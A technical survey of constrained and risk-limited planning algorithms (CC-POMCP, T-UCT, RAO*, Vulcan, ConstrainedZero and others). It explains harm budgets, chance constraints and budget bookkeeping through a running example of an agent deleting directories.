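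Practical planners also need what the mentor provides, an action with a tolerable worst case. Suppose the disk agent has a third option, moving the directory to an archive, which causes a guaranteed harm of 2 through delay. If the archive never fails, a worst-outcome planner chooses it and accepts only 0.6 more expected harm than deletion would cause. If the archive has any chance of losing the data, the worst-outcome planner again rates its options as equal. A planner with an uncertainty set can still distinguish them. If it allows for an archive failure rate of up to 0.1%, it estimates the harm of archiving at 2.1 and the harm of deleting at 4.4, so it archives.

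Luo and colleagues object that such caution is needless once the agent has learned how its environment behaves. Their planner starts out pessimistic, separately estimates its model's uncertainty and the environment's randomness, and returns to ordinary averaging where both are low. It clearly outperformed the methods they compared it with on three benchmark problems. For irreversible harms, the switch to averaging deserves more suspicion than they give it, because the uncertainty estimate comes from a learned model and can be low even when the model is wrong about a rare, harmful event.

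## Keeping expected harm within a budget

With a fixed penalty weight on harm, a planner jumps from plan C, which breaks the limit, to plan A, which achieves nothing. Many planners are instead given the limit itself:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi(s_0)\le d$$

Here $V^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the expected total reward and harm of policy $\pi$, as before, and $d$ is the harm budget.

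Limits on expected harm often make a random policy optimal. With a limit of 1, the best single plan is B, which has a reward of 4. But an agent that tosses a fair coin between A (reward 0, harm 0) and C (reward 10, harm 2) has an expected reward of 5 and an expected harm of exactly 1, even though each run either achieves nothing or does twice the permitted harm.

### A price on harm that the search adjusts

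Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced CC-POMCP in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*. They believe it was the first MCTS planner to keep expected harm within a budget. It works even when the agent can't observe the full state, so each node in the search tree represents a history $h$ of actions and observations. The planner needs only a simulator that returns the next state, an observation, a reward and a harm. It relies mainly on a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the amount it currently subtracts from the reward for each unit of harm.

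1. The planner draws a possible current state from the agent's beliefs.
2. At each decision point it selects the action with the highest value of $Q_R(h,a)-\lambda Q_c(h,a)+\kappa\sqrt{\log N(h)/N(h,a)}$. The first two terms are the estimated reward minus the priced harm, and the last is the usual exploration bonus.
3. From a new point it simulates the rest of the task as usual, but records the total harm as well as the total reward.
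4. On the way back up, it updates two separate running averages for every action on the path, $Q_R$ for reward and $Q_c$ for harm.
5. It finds the action that now scores best at the root without the exploration bonus, and adjusts the price by $\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha_n\,(Q_c(h_0,a)-d)$, where $\alpha_n$ is a step size that shrinks over time. The price can't go below 0 or above a fixed maximum.

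When time runs out, the planner takes the best-scoring action at the root. If several actions score nearly the same, it picks one at random, with probabilities that bring the expected harm to the limit.

Suppose the penalty per unit of harm, $\lambda$, starts at 3 for the three plans. Plan C scores best, with $10-2\times3=4$, but its harm is 1 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 5, plan A scores best and its harm is 1 under the limit, so $\lambda$ falls. It settles near 5, where A and C tie, and the last step chooses between them by a coin toss. Lee and colleagues prove that this method works in general. The best score at each $\lambda$, plus $\lambda$ times the limit, is a convex function of $\lambda$. In the example, this function is $10-\lambda$ below 5 and $\lambda$ above 5. Its minimum, 5, is the expected reward of the coin toss, and the gap between estimated harm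 and the limit shows which way to move $\lambda$.

The proof for the full planner assumes that the search discards its tree whenever the penalty weight on harm changes. The published procedure changes this weight after every run but keeps the tree, so its averages mix runs made with different weights.

Lee and colleagues tested CC-POMCP on Rocksample, in which a simulated Mars rover collects valuable rocks. Each use of the sensor or action with a negative reward counted as a harm of 1, and the limit was also 1. On a 7-by-7 grid with eight rocks, CC-POMCP earned a reward of 9.36 with a harm of 0.56, while an offline planner earned 3.67 and exceeded the limit with a harm of 1.20. On an 11-by-11 grid, CC-POMCP's harm was 0.09, less than a tenth of the limit. In a version of the video game Pong, its harm came close to limits of 100, 50 and 30, but exceeded a limit of 20 by reaching 25.4.

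A simpler approach is to use an ordinary MCTS planner that excludes any action whose estimated harm is above the limit. On Rocksample, this planner's harm was between 12.7 and 16.3, against a limit of 1. Its early estimates came from poor default play and were so high that it ruled out every action and then acted at random.

CC-POMCP is too cautious partly because of how it backs up harm. Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent*, extended the planner to continuous problems such as LightDark, where an agent moves along a line without knowing exactly where it is. The agent can see its position better near a light at 10. Each step it spends above 12 adds a harm of 1, and the limit on expected harm is 0.1. Moving 5 units towards the light is safe because the agent can recover from it, but the ordinary backup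 gave this move an expected harm of 0.32 because it averaged in runs where the search then tried reckless moves. When the planner instead backed up the harm of the least harmful action, the estimate fell to 0.00 and the search chose the move. As with the best-case backup for failure probability, this estimate is correct only if the agent later chooses the least harmful action.

The limit also holds only in the long run. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) notes that such iterative planners need an extra correction at every iteration to guarantee that the constraint holds whenever the search stops. CC-POMCP therefore can't guarantee the limit for an agent that has to act within half a second.

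### Why one price can mislead the search

CC-POMCP adjusts its penalty weight on harm at the root and uses that same weight at every decision point in the tree. Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, give a small example of how this can fail. A cautious first action leads to a low reward. A bolder first action leads to a second choice, where one ending has a high reward but breaks the limit on harm, and the other has the best reward possible within the limit. A high weight leads the search to the cautious ending, and a low weight leads it to the ending that breaks the limit. No single weight leads it to the best permitted ending, because reaching that ending takes a bold action followed by a careful one.

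Plans A, B and C represent the three endings. The search selects B only if the penalty per unit of expected harm is above 6 at the second choice and below 4 at the root.

Stocco and colleagues give each decision point its own penalty weight on harm. A new point starts with its parent's weight, then adjusts it by comparing the harm estimated below that point with the budget remaining there. As the planner moves down the tree, it subtracts each action's average immediate harm from the budget. The selection rule printed in the paper adds the weighted harm, whereas Lee and colleagues subtract it, so the sign is worth checking when implementing the method.

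The experiments used three problems to compare local penalties for harm with a single penalty. In one, Constrained Tiger, the agent can listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before it opens one. In another, Spillpoint, the agent stores carbon dioxide underground and must not let any leak.

| Problem and limit | Price | Reward | Mean harm | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Tiger, 0.9 | Single | −4.83 | 0.66 | 59% |
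| | Local | −16.17 | 0.30 | 27% |
| LightDark, 0.1 | Single | 30.31 | 0.092 | 10% |
| | Local | 28.00 | 0.017 | 2% |
| Spillpoint, 0 | Single | 3.90 | 0.001 | 80% |
| | Local | 3.93 | 0.001 | 90% |

On Tiger, the single harm penalty settled at a low value, and the agent tended to open a door at once. With local penalties, a higher penalty at the root made it listen first. On LightDark, local penalties raised the share of search effort spent on the safe 5-unit move from 49% to 63%, and the agent chose that move in 82% of runs instead of 65%. The difference on Spillpoint is only one run out of ten. Stocco and colleagues point out that a single high penalty works well enough when no harm is acceptable.

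The last column shows the share of individual runs that went over the limit, whereas the stated problem limits expected harm. On Tiger, the planner with a single penalty weight had a mean harm of 0.66, comfortably under the limit of 0.9, and earned far more reward, so it was the better planner by the stated requirement. Local penalty weights reduced the share of runs over the limit. Many designers care more about that share, but neither planner was designed to minimise it.

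If the harm limit applies only at the start, a single penalty weight on harm is enough in principle, provided that the agent may randomise and the search has time to converge. In the example with three plans, the coin toss earns 5 on average and plan B earns 4. Local penalty weights are useful when the search is short, or when the designer doesn't want the agent to toss a coin between a plan that does too much harm and one that achieves nothing. They take longer to converge, because each one has to converge separately.

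### Dividing the budget among outcomes

After the agent acts, it needs a new budget for the rest of the run. Suppose the disk agent has a budget of 2. It starts an irreversible deletion and then learns whether the directory is in use. The deletion has an expected harm of 1 if the directory is unused and 5 if it is in use. Weighted by the probability of each case, the deletion uses 1.4 of the budget, which leaves 0.6 for the clean-up work that follows, which may also do harm.

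The planner has to set an allowance for each outcome, meaning the expected harm that the agent may still cause if that outcome occurs. The allowances and the immediate harm together must not exceed the present budget on average:

$$\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[c(s,a,s')+\gamma_c\,d(s')\big]\le d(s)$$

where $d(s')$ is the allowance after outcome $s'$. Learning about the directory does no harm in itself, and the example has no discounting, so only the allowances count.

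| Allowance if unused | Allowance if in use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | Spends exactly 2 |
| 2 | 11 | Spends 2.9 and breaks the limit |
| 2 | 2 | Declares the in-use branch infeasible, because it needs 5 |

In the last row, the agent keeps its budget of 2 whatever it learns. This rule rejects a deletion with an expected harm of only 1.4. If the agent deletes anyway, its expected harm can exceed the budget. It may use the full 2 when the directory is unused and will still cause a harm of 5 when it is in use, for a total of $0.9\times2+0.1\times5=2.3$.

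*Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) identifies this error in CC-POMCP with a counterexample. The limit on expected harm is 0.5, and an action leads with equal chance to one of two states. In the first state, a harm of 1 occurs whatever the agent does, so the agent must cause no harm in the second to stay within the limit. CC-POMCP carries the limit of 0.5 into both states, so it causes an expected harm of 0.5 in the second state and 0.75 overall.

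Lee and colleagues correctly set the new budget in their text to the plan's predicted harm after the outcome that actually occurred, but the update in their pseudocode ignores the outcome. A builder who follows the pseudocode will reproduce this error. An assessor can find it by checking whether the new budget depends on what the agent has just observed.

### Backing up the whole trade-off

Threshold UCT (T-UCT), a planner proposed by Kurečka and colleagues, stores a curve at each point in the tree giving the highest expected reward for each level of expected harm. It doesn't use a penalty weight to trade harm against reward. A finite list of corner points is enough to describe the curve, because the agent can reach any point on the straight line between two corners by choosing randomly between them.

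Suppose that the disk agent could still cancel the deletion after learning whether the directory is in use, and that finishing is worth a reward of 10. Each branch then has two corner points, one for cancelling and one for finishing. The backup combines them across the branches, weighted by probability:

| Plan | Expected harm | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always cancel | 0 | 0 |
| Finish only if in use | 0.5 | 1 |
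| Finish only if unused | 0.9 | 9 |
| Always finish | 1.4 | 10 |

The planner drops the second plan because a random mixture of the first and third earns 5 at the same expected harm. The other three plans form the curve for starting the deletion. At a decision point, the planner pools the curves of all the available actions and drops dominated points in the same way. It also drops Plan B at this stage, because the mixture of A and C beats it.

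To choose an action, T-UCT finds the two corners whose expected harm is just below and just above the budget, and mixes their actions so that the expected harm equals the budget. If every corner is within the budget, it takes the action with the highest reward. If none is, it takes the action with the lowest harm. During the search, it adds an exploration bonus that raises the estimated reward and lowers the estimated harm of actions it has seldom tried. Each new leaf starts with an extra point of zero harm and zero reward, so that one bad rollout doesn't rule out a branch.

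The planner can also use the curves to divide the budget. With a budget of 1.2 in the table above, the best division allows an expected harm of 1 if the directory is unused and 3 if it is in use. If it is in use, the agent finishes the deletion with probability 0.6 and otherwise cancels, which gives an expected harm of 3. The total expected harm is $0.9\times1+0.1\times3=1.2$, and the expected reward is 9.6.

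If the budget exceeds what the best plan needs, T-UCT shares the surplus among the outcomes, because its harm estimates may be too low and later steps may need it. For the deletion with a budget of 2, the surplus is 0.6 and the allowances are about 1.6 and 5.6. If the budget is too small for any plan, T-UCT subtracts the whole shortfall from the allowance of the outcome that occurs, which keeps the agent on its least harmful course.

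When the agent tosses a coin to choose between two plans, its remaining budget also depends on the result. The budget becomes 2 if the coin picks plan C and 0 if it picks plan A. An agent that kept a budget of 1 in both cases would be planning for a different problem.

Kurečka and colleagues prove that if some plan meets the limit, then with enough runs per decision, T-UCT's expected harm exceeds the limit by at most a chosen margin, however small. The proof doesn't establish how many runs are enough.

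### How the planners compare

Kurečka and colleagues compared T-UCT with CC-POMCP and RAMCP, another planner from 2018. RAMCP builds its search tree for reward alone, then solves a linear program over the finished tree to find the best plan within the harm limit. This can work well if the tree happens to contain good cautious plans, but the search doesn't look for them.

In the Avoid task, an agent collects gold on a grid and may die on a trap. In SoftAvoid, each trap does a small, certain harm instead. The Manhattan task has a vehicle driving between 250 junctions with travel times based on real traffic data. It can accept or decline maintenance requests, earns 1 for each one it reaches, and does a harm of 0.1 if it arrives late. The planners had up to 25 milliseconds per decision on small grids, 50 on large grids and 500 in Manhattan. Kurečka and colleagues ran each configuration 300 times.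 The table shows the percentage of configurations in which the average harm met the limit, at the longest time allowed:

| Task | T-UCT | CC-POMCP | RAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small grids | 78 | 59 | 69 |
| Avoid, large grids | 76 | 77 | 40 |
| SoftAvoid, small grids | 96 | 92 | 70 |
| SoftAvoid, large grids | 81 | 91 | 52 |
| Manhattan | 75 | 94 | 25 |

CC-POMCP refused almost every request in Manhattan, which is why it seems to perform best there. T-UCT collected up to ten times as much reward as CC-POMCP in configurations where both planners met the limit. RAMCP collected high reward but often exceeded the limit. It underestimated harm, and its budget update then let the allowance grow until it no longer restricted anything.

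The strict count in the table can penalize a planner for using its full budget. If the planner's true expected harm equals the limit exactly, its average over 300 runs will exceed the limit about half the time by chance. Kurečka and colleagues therefore also report a looser test, which checks whether the data rule out an expected harm more than 0.05 above the limit. T-UCT passes this test in every Manhattan configuration. However, the test is lenient at small limits, since its margin is a third of the smallest nonzero limit, 0.15.

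Backing up T-UCT's curves takes more computation than backing up a pair of averages. On the large Avoid grids, T-UCT completed about 1,000 runs per decision, compared with 2,600 for CC-POMCP. In Manhattan, where the simulator was slow, the two planners completed similar numbers of runs. So T-UCT is most attractive when simulation takes up most of the computing time, as it probably does for an agent that uses a slow world model.

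*C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a group of neural networks to predict harm before the search begins, using a more accurate simulator than the planner can use when it acts. During the search, the planner cuts off any action for which the harm already done on the path plus the harm the networks predict exceeds the limit. On Rocksample, C-MCTS earned more reward than CC-POMCP and broke the limit less often.

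When the networks' predictions differ too much, C-MCTS ignores them and explores the action as if it were safe. With a strict disagreement threshold of 0.1, the planner ignored most predictions and exceeded the harm limit, but it stayed within the limit when the threshold was 0.5. For rare or unfamiliar harms, disagreement among the networks would be a better reason to block an action than to allow it.

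### Plans that are reckless on some branches

C-MCTS requires every branch to stay within the full limit minus the harm already done. This is the rule that rejected the deletion for the disk agent with a budget of 2. The rejection is wrong only if the limit is meant to apply to expected harm from the start, which lets a plan offset a dangerous branch against a safe one. Some designers wouldn't accept that.

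*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover choosing between two tunnels, with a limit of 5 on expected harm. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving through it if it is rocky causes a harm of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. Before choosing, the rover gets a sensor reading that is right 80% of the time. Entering tunnel A has an expected harm of 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "clear" one. The two readings are equally likely, so a rover that enters tunnel A regardless of the reading has an expected harm of exactly 5.

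This plan is optimal because it meets the limit and earns 12, compared with 10 for tunnel B. Yet in half of all runs, the rover enters the tunnel even though it estimates the harm at 8 and a harmless tunnel is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". They stress that it results from how the problem is stated, so a better algorithm for the same problem won't remove it.

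The rover's behaviour also changes if it replans along the way. If it replans with a limit of 5 after a "rocky" reading, it chooses tunnel B. The original plan was to enter tunnel A in both cases, so the rover no longer earns the reward that made the first step attractive. In a test on a simplified version of the problem, the near-optimal planner CGCP earned 12.00 when it followed its original plan and 6.12 when it replanned at each step. Choosing tunnel B from the start would have earned 10.

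The remedy that Ho and colleagues propose is to apply the limit after every history that the agent might reach. The expected harm of the actions already taken, plus the expected harm still to come, must never exceed the original limit. The remaining allowance follows a simple rule:

$$d(h_0)=d,\qquad d(h_{t+1})=\frac{d(h_t)-c(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c}$$

where $b_t$ is the agent's belief about the state and $c(b_t,a_t)$ is the expected harm of its action under that belief. After a "rocky" reading, the rover still has an allowance of 5, so it can't enter tunnel A with an expected harm of 8. Ho and colleagues prove that some optimal plan under these limits needs no randomness, and that a step-by-step backup works once the remaining allowance is part of the state. Among the three plans from earlier, B becomes the best, since a coin toss can no longer excuse plan C.

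Their planner, ARCS, never broke these stricter limits in the tests. The cost in reward, compared with CGCP following its original plan, varied widely:

| Problem | CGCP: runs over the limit | CGCP: reward | ARCS: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51% | 12.00 | 10.00 |
| Constrained Tiger | 75% | −1.69 | −5.75 |
| Rocksample, 5 by 5 | 41% | 11.98 | 11.77 |
| Rocksample, 7 by 7 | 36% | 10.78 | 6.61 |
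| Tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 1.03 |

Here, a run exceeds the limit if its remaining allowance falls below zero, which CGCP isn't designed to prevent. The stricter limits barely reduced the reward on the smaller Rocksample grid. On the larger one they reduced it by more than a third, though some of the loss may come from ARCS running out of time. ARCS is an offline planner, and on some problems it may never finish.

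Limits of this kind depend on what the agent knows, so an agent can sometimes loosen them by knowing less. If the rover could switch off its sensor, its expected harm in tunnel A would stay at 5 and the plan would be allowed. Similarly, with a limit of 2, the disk agent may delete if it never checks whether the directory is in use. If it checks and can't cancel, the branch with a harm of 5 makes the plan inadmissible. A designer who adopts such limits may need to require the agent to check before it acts.

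### What happens with a fresh budget at every step

An agent that replans before each action needs to subtract the expected harm of its earlier actions from its budget. Suppose the disk agent has 20 directories to consider, all as risky as the first, and a budget of 2 for the whole job. Each deletion adds 1.4 to the expected harm. If the planner starts every decision with a fresh budget of 2, each deletion is within the limit and the agent deletes all 20. The total expected harm is then 28, fourteen times the limit, and the chance of losing data at least once is about 25%.

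Subtracting only the harm that has happened barely helps. The budget stays at 2 until data are lost, so the agent keeps deleting until then, and its expected harm over 20 directories is 24.6. The agent has to subtract the expected harm of each action whether or not the harm occurs. Kurečka and colleagues write that a fair gamble on a harm of $C$ adds at least $C/2$ to the expected total "irrespective of the gamble's outcome". When expected harm is subtracted, the first deletion leaves 0.6 of the budget, which is enough to make a second deletion with 43% probability.

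The planner therefore has to track the remaining budget as well as the state. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this with a small example. Two actions lead to the same state, one with a cost of 0 and the other with a cost of 1. A risky action, also with a cost of 1, is then available. If the total budget is 1, the agent may take the risky action only if its first action had a cost of 0. A search tree normally keeps the two histories separate, but a planner that merges identical states to save memory loses the distinction unless it stores the remaining budget with each state.

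Fresh limits can still make sense as a requirement on a single plan. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the expected future harm after every reachable history to stay below a limit set by the current state. For instance, a robot that enters a crowded room should have a low risk of collision from then on, however safe its journey has been. The requirement also applies at the start, so the plan's total expected harm stays within the starting limit. This is no longer guaranteed if the agent keeps replacing its plan. Unlike Ho and colleagues, Gan and Mandal don't deduct past harm, so an agent that has already caused an accident is held to the same limit as one that hasn't.

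The best plan may have to act differently in the same state depending on how the agent got there. Finding even an approximately optimal plan that ignores history is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Allowing the plan to use history makes the problem easier. One method computes the set of reward and harm pairs achievable from each state, much like T-UCT's curves, and then only has to remember the current target pair. It finds a nearly optimal plan in polynomial time, with small violations of the limits, but it needs a complete model of a finite problem.

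Work on budgets in language-model agents has mostly dealt with money and time. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple check that carries the remaining budget forward correctly. Before each tool call, the planner simulates one complete run and blocks the call if the projected cost exceeds the remaining budget. According to the paper, one lucky simulation can understate the cost. This problem is much worse for rare harms, because a single simulated deletion shows no loss 98.6% of the time, so the check would nearly always allow the deletion, whatever the budget.

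More simulations help, but results on money and time limits are a poor guide to how many an agent needs to detect rare harm. In *On Time, Within Budget* (2026), a planner for agent workflows with a $20 budget and a two-hour deadline succeeded 96.4% of the time with 64 simulations and 96.9% with 256, while its average planning time rose from 18 to 67 seconds. The paper uses 64, a reasonable choice for this task. For the disk agent, however, 64 simulated deletions would show no loss 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for 256.

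## Limiting the probability of failure

A budget for expected harm suits losses that add up. For a collision, or the loss of the only copy of a file, designers more often state the requirement as a chance, such as "no more than 1% of missions may end in a crash". The planner's problem is then

$$\max_\pi V^\pi(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad er(s_0,\pi)\le\Delta$$

Here $er(s_0,\pi)$ is the execution risk, the probability that policy $\pi$ ever enters a failure state, and $\Delta$ is the limit. If failure ends the run, a planner with a harm budget can handle this problem by giving failure a harm of 1. But failure probability also has its own recursion, which several planners use directly.

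### From one step to the whole plan

Let $p$ be the chance that the next step fails, and $p'$ the chance that the plan fails later, given that it survives the next step. The plan fails either now, with probability $p$, or later, with probability $(1-p)p'$, so

$$er = p+(1-p)\,p'$$

If several safe states can follow, $p'$ is the average of their risks, weighted by how likely each one is after survival. Ayton and Williams write the same recursion as a sum over safe next states:

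$$er(s)=p+\sum_{s'\ \text{safe}}p(s'\mid s,a)\,er(s')$$

The factor $1-p$ has disappeared because the probabilities of the safe states already sum to $1-p$. Code that uses these probabilities and also multiplies by $1-p$ counts survival twice and understates the risk.

For the disk agent, the upper fork only determines whether the directory is in use, so $p=0$ there and the recursion gives the same 1.4% as before. This is within a limit of 2% but exceeds a limit of 1%.

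Many planners simply add the risks of the steps. With an independent risk of 0.5% at each step, the two methods compare as follows:

| Steps | Recursion | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 200 | 63% | 100% |

The sum of the per-step risks is never below the true risk of the whole path, however the failures depend on one another. This is Boole's inequality, which *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes as the historical way to replace one limit on a whole path with a separate limit on each step. If the sum is small, it exceeds the true risk only slightly. Twenty independent steps at 0.1% each have a true risk of 1.98% and a sum of 2%. Fixing equal shares in advance is more restrictive than limiting the sum, because a planner that allows 0.1% per step has to reject a plan with one step at 0.3% even if the other nineteen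 are safe.

Limiting the risk of failure at each step limits the risk for the whole run only if the number of steps is also fixed. Under a limit of 0.5% per step, an agent that takes the full risk at every step has a 63% chance of failing within 200 steps, and it is certain to fail if it runs forever. According to the same paper, there is not yet a way to compute the best policy under an infinite-horizon limit without conservative approximations.

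The probability of surviving a single path of independent steps is the product of the probabilities of surviving each step, so the quantities $-\ln(1-p)$ add exactly, where $p$ is the probability of failure at a step. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) uses a transformation of this kind so that an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can plan under a chance constraint. Where chance determines which branch the path takes, the planner has to average probabilities instead.

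### What survival reveals

The recursion is exact as long as $p'$ is the chance of failing later given survival so far. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian et al., 2024) derives the same formula by assuming that present and future failures are independent, but that assumption isn't needed if $p'$ is conditional on survival. If $p'$ isn't conditional on survival and the failures are dependent, the result can be too low or too high.

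Suppose one of twenty directories holds the only copy of a needed file, and the agent deletes all twenty in turn. The file is certain to be lost, but the recursion gives a total risk of only 64% if it uses each deletion's standalone risk of 5%. Each safe deletion makes it more likely that the next directory holds the file. If the file has survived so far, the risk is 1/20 for the first deletion, then 1/19, 1/18 and so on, up to 1 for the last. Adding the twenty 5% risks gives 100%, which is correct here because the file can be lost only once.

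Now suppose the failures share a hidden cause. With probability 1.4% the backup system is broken and every deletion loses data, and otherwise no deletion does. Deleting twenty directories then has the same 1.4% risk as deleting one. A planner that treats the deletions as independent estimates the risk at 24.6% and refuses a job that is much safer than its estimate. If failure requires several things to go wrong together, assuming independence underestimates the risk when they share a cause. For example, if a file and its backup each have a 1.4% chance of loss, the chance of losing both is 0.02% if the losses are independent, but 1.4% if they come from a single fault that destroys both.

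A planner can update its beliefs during the search to reflect that the robot has survived so far. In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman represent the robot's belief as a set of sampled possible states. Before simulating the next action, their planner discards the samples in which the robot has already failed and resamples from the rest, since a robot about to act must have survived. It does this only for the safety estimate and computes rewards from the full set.

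The correction can be small. Suppose the disk agent must delete twenty directories that are either all unused or all in use, with the usual probabilities. After twenty deletions without a loss, the chance that the directories are in use falls from 10% to 4.6%, and the risk that the next deletion causes a loss falls from 1.4% to 1.2%. The risk of a loss over the whole job is 22.8%, compared with 24.6% if the planner ignores the evidence from earlier safe deletions.

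### Why a limit on the whole plan couples its branches

The disk agent in the earlier example can cancel after it learns whether the directory is in use. Finishing in the unused branch adds 0.9 percentage points to the plan's risk and finishing in the in-use branch adds 0.5, so a 1% limit allows a plan that finishes in either branch but not in both.

Whether the agent may finish in the in-use branch therefore depends on what it plans to do in the other branch, even though no run visits both. An ordinary backup can't account for this, because it chooses the best action at each point using only what lies below it. An agent that may randomise can use up the limit exactly, as with a harm budget. Without randomisation, finding the best plan is NP-complete, as Ayton and Williams note, so exact methods generally become impractical as the problem grows.

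### Pruning with bounds

Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) keep the limit on the probability of failure for the whole plan. Their planner, RAO\*, works for agents that can't observe the full state. To speed up the search, it expands the most promising partial plan first, using an upper bound on the reward and a lower bound on the risk from the parts it has not explored.

The second estimate, a lower bound on risk, lets the planner discard plans early. Suppose the limit is 1% and the agent has a one in ten chance of reaching some branch. If the lower bound for that branch is above 10%, the branch alone breaks the limit and the planner can discard the plan without looking further. If the bound is only 5%, the branch uses at least half the limit and the planner has to examine the other branches.

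RAO\* finds the best deterministic plan up to a fixed horizon, and Santana and colleagues demonstrated it on restoring power supplies and on autonomous science missions. Its speed depends on good bounds, which are hard to construct for unfamiliar environments. According to Ayton and Williams, in the worst case it has to recompute the best plan whenever it adds new states, and may go through every possible plan. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) points out that RAO\* also leaves out randomised plans.

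### Vulcan's local test

Ayton and Williams's planner, Vulcan, replaces the coupled limit with a test on one history at a time. Take any complete run that stays safe, and let $r_i$ be the immediate failure risk of its $i$-th action. The run passes if

$$\frac{1-\prod_i(1-r_i)}{\prod_i(1-r_i)}\le\Delta$$

The numerator is the chance that this sequence of actions would have failed, and the denominator is the chance that it would have survived, so the left side is the odds of failure. Ayton and Williams prove that the average of these odds over all possible runs, counting runs that fail as 0, equals the execution risk of the whole plan. If every safe run satisfies the inequality, the average is at most $\Delta$, and so is the plan's execution risk. The planner never has to compare branches, so it can use ordinary tree search and delete any action that leads to a run violating the inequality.

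The test is sufficient but not necessary, so it can reject a plan whose overall risk is within the limit. In the disk example, suppose the agent starts an irreversible deletion and then learns whether the directory is in use. The odds of failure are 1.01% on the unused branch and 5.26% on the in-use branch. With a limit of 2%, Vulcan rejects the deletion because of the in-use branch, although the plan's overall risk is 1.4%. If the builder models the deletion as a single action with a risk of 1.4%, the odds are 1.42% and the deletion passes. The result can therefore depend on whether the agent learns a fact before or after the risky step in the model.

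Vulcan also accepts a limit that rises with expected reward, as long as each extra unit of reward allows no more additional risk than the one before. Ayton and Williams give the example of an underwater vehicle exploring the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa. Under a low fixed limit, the vehicle would avoid obstacles even if the best samples were next to them, while under a high one it would take large risks for slightly better samples. They recommend basing the limit on the average reward of the actions taken, rather than the reward received in a particular run, so that a rare run with a poor reward doesn't rule out a good action.

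Vulcan was tested on a game with three gambling machines, each with an unknown payout rate and a 0.05% to 0.15% chance per play of breaking down and ending the game. The player could also stop at any time for a small, certain reward. A version of Vulcan that searches exhaustively earned the same reward as the best deterministic plan in a game of two plays and 2.2% to 3.3% less in games of three to eight plays. It was 50 to 600 times faster than linear programming methods.

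RAO\* was about twice as fast as Vulcan in games of up to seven plays. In a game of ten plays, RAO\* took 3,516 seconds to find the best plan, while Vulcan needed 310 seconds to return complete plans reliably. Vulcan's plans lost 1.2% of the reward on average. On a simulated exploration task with about 35 trillion possible histories, Vulcan produced a plan in three minutes. The vehicle moved towards a narrow gap between obstacles and went through only if its measurements on the way were promising enough.

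If the search stops early, the test covers only the part of the tree that Vulcan has explored. To reduce this problem, Vulcan checks the unsampled outcomes of each action in its chosen plan before returning it. In the gambling game, short searches often gave plans that looked better than they were, and the expected reward fell as further sampling found runs that broke the limit.

### Backing up the best permitted path

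Carpin and Thayer's 2022 planner stores a failure probability for each action and backs up the best case. *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Carpin, 2024) develops the method for a robot that collects rewards at various places and has to reach its destination within a time or energy budget. Travel times are random, and failure means exceeding the budget.

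For each possible next place, the tree stores the reward and failure probability of one path. If that path is within the limit, the backup replaces it only with a path that is also within the limit and earns more. If it exceeds the limit, the backup replaces it with any path that has a lower failure probability. Because the two values are replaced together, they always belong to the same path, so the backup never combines the reward of a risky action with the failure probability of a safe one. While exploring, the search favours actions with a high value of $Q(1-F)$ plus the usual exploration bonus, where $Q$ is the estimated reward and $F$ is the estimated failure probability.

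Carpin compared the planner with an integer-programming solver that had up to 600 seconds per problem. On random maps with 10 to 40 places, the planner earned at least roughly nine-tenths of the solver's reward and failed less often in 13 of 16 comparisons. On public benchmark maps with 16 to 70 places, it earned at least 72% of the solver's reward and was at least 50 times faster.

These random-map comparisons used limits of 5% and 10%, and the planner estimated each risk from 100 simulated runs. A stricter limit would require many more runs. For example, a path with a true risk of 2% fails at most once in 100 runs about 40% of the time, so it would often pass a limit of 1%. The planner also applies the full limit again whenever it replans, so the limit on the first plan does not automatically hold for the whole journey, for the same reason as with a fresh harm budget.

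### Learning to predict failure

Simulating many runs from each leaf takes a lot of computation, especially if the agent must update its beliefs at every step. ConstrainedZero, the planner by Moss and colleagues, trains a neural network to estimate failure probability instead. It extends the approach of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by combining tree search with networks that suggest moves and evaluate positions. The planner generates complete simulated episodes, marks each as failed or not, and trains the network to predict, from the agent's current belief, the reward, the action the search chooses and the probability of failure.

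During a search, the network supplies $p'$ at each leaf. The planner then works back up the path with

$$p\leftarrow p+\delta(1-p)\,p'$$

where $\delta$ is a discount on future failure, and at each action it keeps a running average $F$ of the results. Like other visit-weighted averages, $F$ can overstate the risk. The planner selects the action with the best combination of reward and exploration bonus among those whose $F$ is below a threshold.

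The threshold starts at the stated limit. During the search, the planner raises the threshold whenever an action's estimated risk exceeds it, and otherwise lowers it by a much smaller amount. The planner then moves the threshold, if necessary, to lie between the lowest and highest risk estimates of the actions tried so far, which guarantees that at least one action is available. The threshold used for choosing actions never drops below the stated limit.

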